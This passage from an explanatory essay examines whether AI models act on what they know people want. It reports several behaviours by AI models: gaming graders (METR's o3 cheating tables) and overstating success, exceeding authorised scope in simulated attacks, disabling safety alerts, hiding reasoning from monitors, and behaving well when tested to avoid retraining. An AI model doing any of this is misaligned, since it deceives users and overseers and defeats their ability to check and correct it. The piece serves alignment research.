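Barnett's second item differs from his first because an AI that merely understands values might lie about them or say nothing. As evidence of what MIRI had expected, he cited a 2017 talk in which Soares retold the story of Mickey Mouse asking an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, only for the broom to flood the room. Soares blamed this first on the objective, which left out most of what Mickey cared about. He treated writing the objective and getting a machine to pursue it as separate problems. Barnett thought near-future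 AIs were unlikely to fail dramatically at a task like this, because GPT-4 already generally did what he meant rather than what he literally asked.

Barnett also defended the modest standard in the second item. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky describes someone who wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building and gets a result he didn't want. The wish leaves out the judgments an ordinary person would make about the possible outcomes, such as that a rescue without burns is better than one with them. Barnett saw no reason to demand better moral judgment than an ordinary person's.

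### The replies

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He had always been writing about getting human values into a machine's preferences, which is different from getting them into its predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need them, but they were never the obstacle. He has since added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* explaining that the complexity of human values matters because so much would have to go into an AI's preferences.

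Barnett replied that this was a response to a claim he hadn't made, and he was right on that narrow point. One participant then tried to state the disagreement more exactly. In this summary, the older view is that human values are so complicated that a machine is very unlikely to end up with them by chance, while Barnett thinks a designer no longer has to spell them out because a short instruction to ask a language model what is good would be enough. Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary.

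A critic objected that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is also short, and nobody thinks that would solve much. Others replied that the comparison was unfair because a stranger would be slow and know nothing about the situation, while a language model could be part of the system and have access to everything the system knew. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the rest of the system would follow the language model's answer.

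Soares made a different objection, that answering moral questions about as well as a person does isn't the hard part of specifying values. A model may know that if Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, someone should call an ambulance, but such answers don't describe a future that a very powerful machine could safely maximise. Soares didn't think ordinary people could write that description, so a model that matched them wouldn't have one either. The railway example supports him, since a function that is right about nearly every option can still be wrong about the one that a powerful search finds.

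Barnett asked what sort of moral judgment people could make that models still couldn't make by 2028. He said the standard was unreasonable if no human could identify what was worth optimising for. Soares answered that sufficiently careful people could identify it indirectly, by telling a machine to work out what people would want after reflection rather than describing it themselves. Getting that instruction right matters a lot, because if the machine consulted a model's imitation of human reflection instead of real people, small flaws in the imitation could lead to large differences in the conclusion. But Soares thought most of the difficulty lay in getting a machine to aim at anything its designer chose.

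Another argument from the same discussion is that better knowledge might not help with that last step, because a richer picture of the world makes both good and bad aims easier to describe. Suppose training tends to produce simple aims, and each extra bit needed to describe an aim halves its probability. For a model with modest knowledge, describing "what people value" might take 30 bits and "whatever gets a high score" 25, which makes the second aim 32 times as likely. For a model with more knowledge, the same aims could take 12 bits and 7. Both are now much easier to describe, but the second is still 32 times as likely. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the gap could favour human values instead.

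Barnett didn't claim to have shown that GPT-4 cared about anything. But he later found it more plausible that its good behaviour reflected real alignment that had generalised in the ordinary way than that the model was faking. He also expected that people could judge a machine slightly more capable than themselves, use those judgements to train it, and then use it to help train the next one. A critic doubted that GPT-4 was aligned or capable enough for this to work.

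Barnett's argument is strongest as a claim about everyday cases. In 2016, developers had no system that could give a sensible answer when asked whether a plan was acceptable, and now they do. This is progress on specification, in the opening section's sense, although it falls well short of a function that is safe to maximise. It also doesn't show whether the system's answer has any influence on what the system does, which researchers could test directly by 2025.

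### Models that cheat and know it

Programs have long exploited the way they are scored. One early program, meant to win a boat race, learned to drive in circles collecting bonus items. A lack of knowledge explains that case well enough, since the program had no information about what a race was or what its designers wanted.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on long technical tasks, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers got high scores by tampering with the scoring or finding the answers instead of doing the work. This behaviour is called *reward hacking*. Ignorance doesn't account for these cases, because the models could explain why such behaviour was undesirable and said they would never do it.

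METR looked most closely at o3, a model from OpenAI. On one task, after o3 had produced a plan to cheat, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR also tried adding a sentence or two to the instructions of one task, running each version 20 times. Rogero reprints the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| What METR added to the instructions | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
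|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| This will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

The differences between the rows could easily be due to chance. A model with a fixed 80% chance of cheating would cheat in 14 or fewer of 20 runs about one time in five. Telling o3 in plain words what the user wanted barely changed what it did. By our definition, o3 knew what the user wanted and didn't act on it.

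This was only one task, however, and it was unusually likely to elicit cheating. Across a large set of METR's software tasks, o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs, although METR may have missed some cases. On a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, or roughly 30% of runs. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could see the scoring program on those tasks, or because they were harder. On some tasks where it had cheated, o3 reliably said that it had done what the user intended, so part of the cheating was a misunderstanding.

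There are other ways to defend the model. It may have treated the tests as a game in which finding loopholes was part of the challenge. The story about Alzheimer's research was also a little contrived, and METR can't rule out that o3 would have behaved better if it had believed the stakes were real. But people who took the same tests behaved very differently. METR paid them more for higher scores, and knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. (People also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.)

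METR's explanation fits the robot with two cues. Developers train models like o3 both on people's judgments of their answers and on technical tasks scored by a program. METR's tests look much more like the technical tasks. METR didn't reward o3 for its scores, so o3 had presumably learned to cheat in training. If so, training on people's judgments in more varied situations could fix the problem. METR considers this possible, but notes that developers already have good commercial reasons to fix it and that several hadn't.

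### The evidence from 2026

Rogero works for MIRI, a party to the dispute with Barnett, but the later findings he collects point in different directions. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on early versions of one set of tasks. Of three comparisons between stronger and weaker models, two found that stronger models generally cheat more, with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception in one and Claude models as the exception in the other. The third found that stronger models cheat less.

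The second of these comparisons used tasks that nobody can pass honestly, so every pass is a cheat. This design is good because it separates what the user wants from what the score rewards. The US standards body NIST reports that some leading models cheated on most of these tasks. Models will seldom face an impossible task with an automatic scorer in ordinary use, so this result is weak evidence of how often they cheat there. Transluce has better evidence, from real conversations between programmers and coding assistants. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of assistants overstating their success or weakening checks on their work, and rated nearly 2% of the conversations as severe.

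Some of this cheating may come from a mistaken idea of what users want. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, the model's written reasoning gave an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, which the benchmark's author thought suggested that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. If a model really considers a loophole a fair solution, it has misunderstood what the user wants. But a model already inclined to use the loophole for other reasons could also produce such a rationale.

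Whether a model acts on what it knows about human values may depend heavily on context. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model which learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback then removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. The model presumably knew as much about human values in the complex tasks as in the chats, so a difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference in behaviour.

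The most successful remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the scoring was allowed. The two-cue robot suggests why this might work. Rewarding the model for cheating when its instructions forbid it teaches the model to give less weight to instructions, but the same reward doesn't have that effect when the instructions permit cheating. Rogero cautions that researchers don't understand well why the method works and have found gaps in it.

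On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do without checking back. In some tests it also did not accurately report what it had done, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work to users.

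These reports don't establish that GPT-6.1 Astra knew it was exceeding its authority. Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute give stronger evidence that a model knew this. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. In some runs it recognised that an action was outside the permitted scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In some tests, however, the instructions said that anything not listed was out of bounds.

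The institute ran these tests with OpenAI's usual safeguards turned off, and noted that the model might have behaved differently because it could tell it was in a simulation. This weakens the comparison with real use. But the instructions applied to the simulation too, and the institute still counted the behaviour as a failure to follow them.

OpenAI doesn't regard these as isolated lapses. In September 2026, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes the company as saying that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, so the reports don't show how common such behaviour is among the enormous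 number of tasks its models do.

The evidence from both years suggests that models' knowledge of human wishes influences their actions but doesn't determine them. Models usually do what people ask, which would be surprising if this knowledge had no effect. But when a task is hard and a model can get a high score another way, it may act against the user's wishes, and instructions that spell out those wishes don't reliably prevent this. The evidence doesn't refute Barnett, who never said that knowledge would be enough, but it weakens the case for predicting a model's conduct from its good answers about ethics.

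### Inferring a machine's aims from its behaviour

If a machine can know what people want without pursuing it, people need a way to find out what it does pursue. The natural idea is to reverse the roles in inverse reinforcement learning, so that people observe the machine's behaviour and infer its reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems also apply here, because they cover any agent whose behaviour comes from a reward function and a planner. Suppose a model finishes a task and gives a false account of what it did. It may be trying to hide something, or it may keep a poor record of its own steps. As with Clara's cigarette, the behaviour alone doesn't show which, so calling the account "deceptive" assumes that the model was trying to hide something.

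Good behaviour is ambiguous too. Suppose a model has one of three aims:

- to do what its users want;
- to get a high score;
- to get a high score, but only when it expects nobody to check.

Suppose we start by giving these aims probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. We then run tests in which cheating would pay. A model with the first aim cheats 5% of the time, through misunderstanding, and a model with the second cheats 80% of the time. A model with the third aim expects testers to check, so it behaves exactly like the first. If the model passes three tests without cheating, the probabilities become:

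| Aim | Before testing | After three honest runs | After any number of honest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users want | 45% | 81% | at most 82% |
| A high score | 45% | 1% | close to 0% |
| A high score when nobody checks | 10% | 18% | about 18% |

The tests are useful because they nearly rule out the second aim. But they also make the third aim more likely than it was before, and further tests of this kind won't lower its probability. The 10% starting probability for the third aim is invented. Someone who thinks that aim very unlikely can start with a much lower figure, and the tests can't show whether they are right to do so.

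One response is to test the model when it doesn't expect a check. That becomes harder as models get better at recognising tests, and the AI Security Institute's caveat about simulations shows that evaluators already have to allow for this. A model with some unrelated long-term aim could also pass even an unannounced test if it behaves well for now to keep developers from retraining it.

A machine's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its aim, so knowing the aim isn't always enough to predict what it will do. Suppose a robot aims to protect Ana's sleep and has learned not to bring her coffee after four o'clock. It may have learned that caffeine keeps her awake, or only that late cups come before bad nights. As long as all the coffee in the house contains caffeine, the robot behaves the same way with either belief. If Ana buys decaf and asks for a cup after four, the robot will bring it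 if it has the first belief and refuse if it has the second. Watching it for another year with ordinary coffee wouldn't have told her which belief it had.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases like those tested. A system that makes ten million decisions a day could still fail almost 10,000 times a day. This also assumes that testers notice every failure, but they miss some. METR used two methods to look for cheating in runs by an older Claude model. One found three cases and the other found four, including two of the first method's three, so they found five in total. If the second method caught two thirds of all cases, there were about six, including one that neither method found. This estimate is based on very few cases, and a cheat that one method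 misses is probably harder for the other to catch, so the true total may be higher. METR says its counts may be significant underestimates.

In some ways, machines are easier to study than people. Researchers can put a model through the same situation a thousand times, or change one of its beliefs and leave everything else alone, which they can't do with a person. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, trained o3 on a set of claims about what users and developers preferred and what the automatic grader rewarded, then watched what it did when human instructions and the grader conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on.

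This experiment comes closest so far to directly measuring whether a model's knowledge of people's wishes affects what it does. It varies what the model believes and observes whether its actions change too, which is how we defined acting on knowledge. It also suggests that o3's cheating was more than a habit picked up from familiar tasks, since a habit wouldn't depend on new information about the grader. But it is one experiment on one model, and beliefs that researchers plant in training may not work like those a model has acquired from ordinary text.

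Researchers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. This can distinguish aims that lead to the same action, much as reading Alice's thoughts would show whether she called at poker to win or to lose. METR built a classifier to look for signs of cheating in models' written reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on o3's reasoning from 2,752 of METR's earlier queries. METR read the flagged examples and confirmed that they contained reasoning about cheating.

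Evidence of cheating in a model's reasoning is easy to destroy. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor finds such evidence, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not writing about it, and the training rewards both equally. METR cites experiments in which strong training pressure led models to evade the monitor instead of reliably giving up cheating. It prefers to use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then fix those. According to Engadget, OpenAI's plan for GPT-6.1 Astra's successors is to look for the root cause and then use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. Whether that changes what the models aim at will depend on how well the people scoring them can recognise correct behaviour.

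Finding the cause may take time. In October 2026, after disclosing that its agents had interfered with an internal monitoring system, OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation for their behaviour (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts*, 2026).
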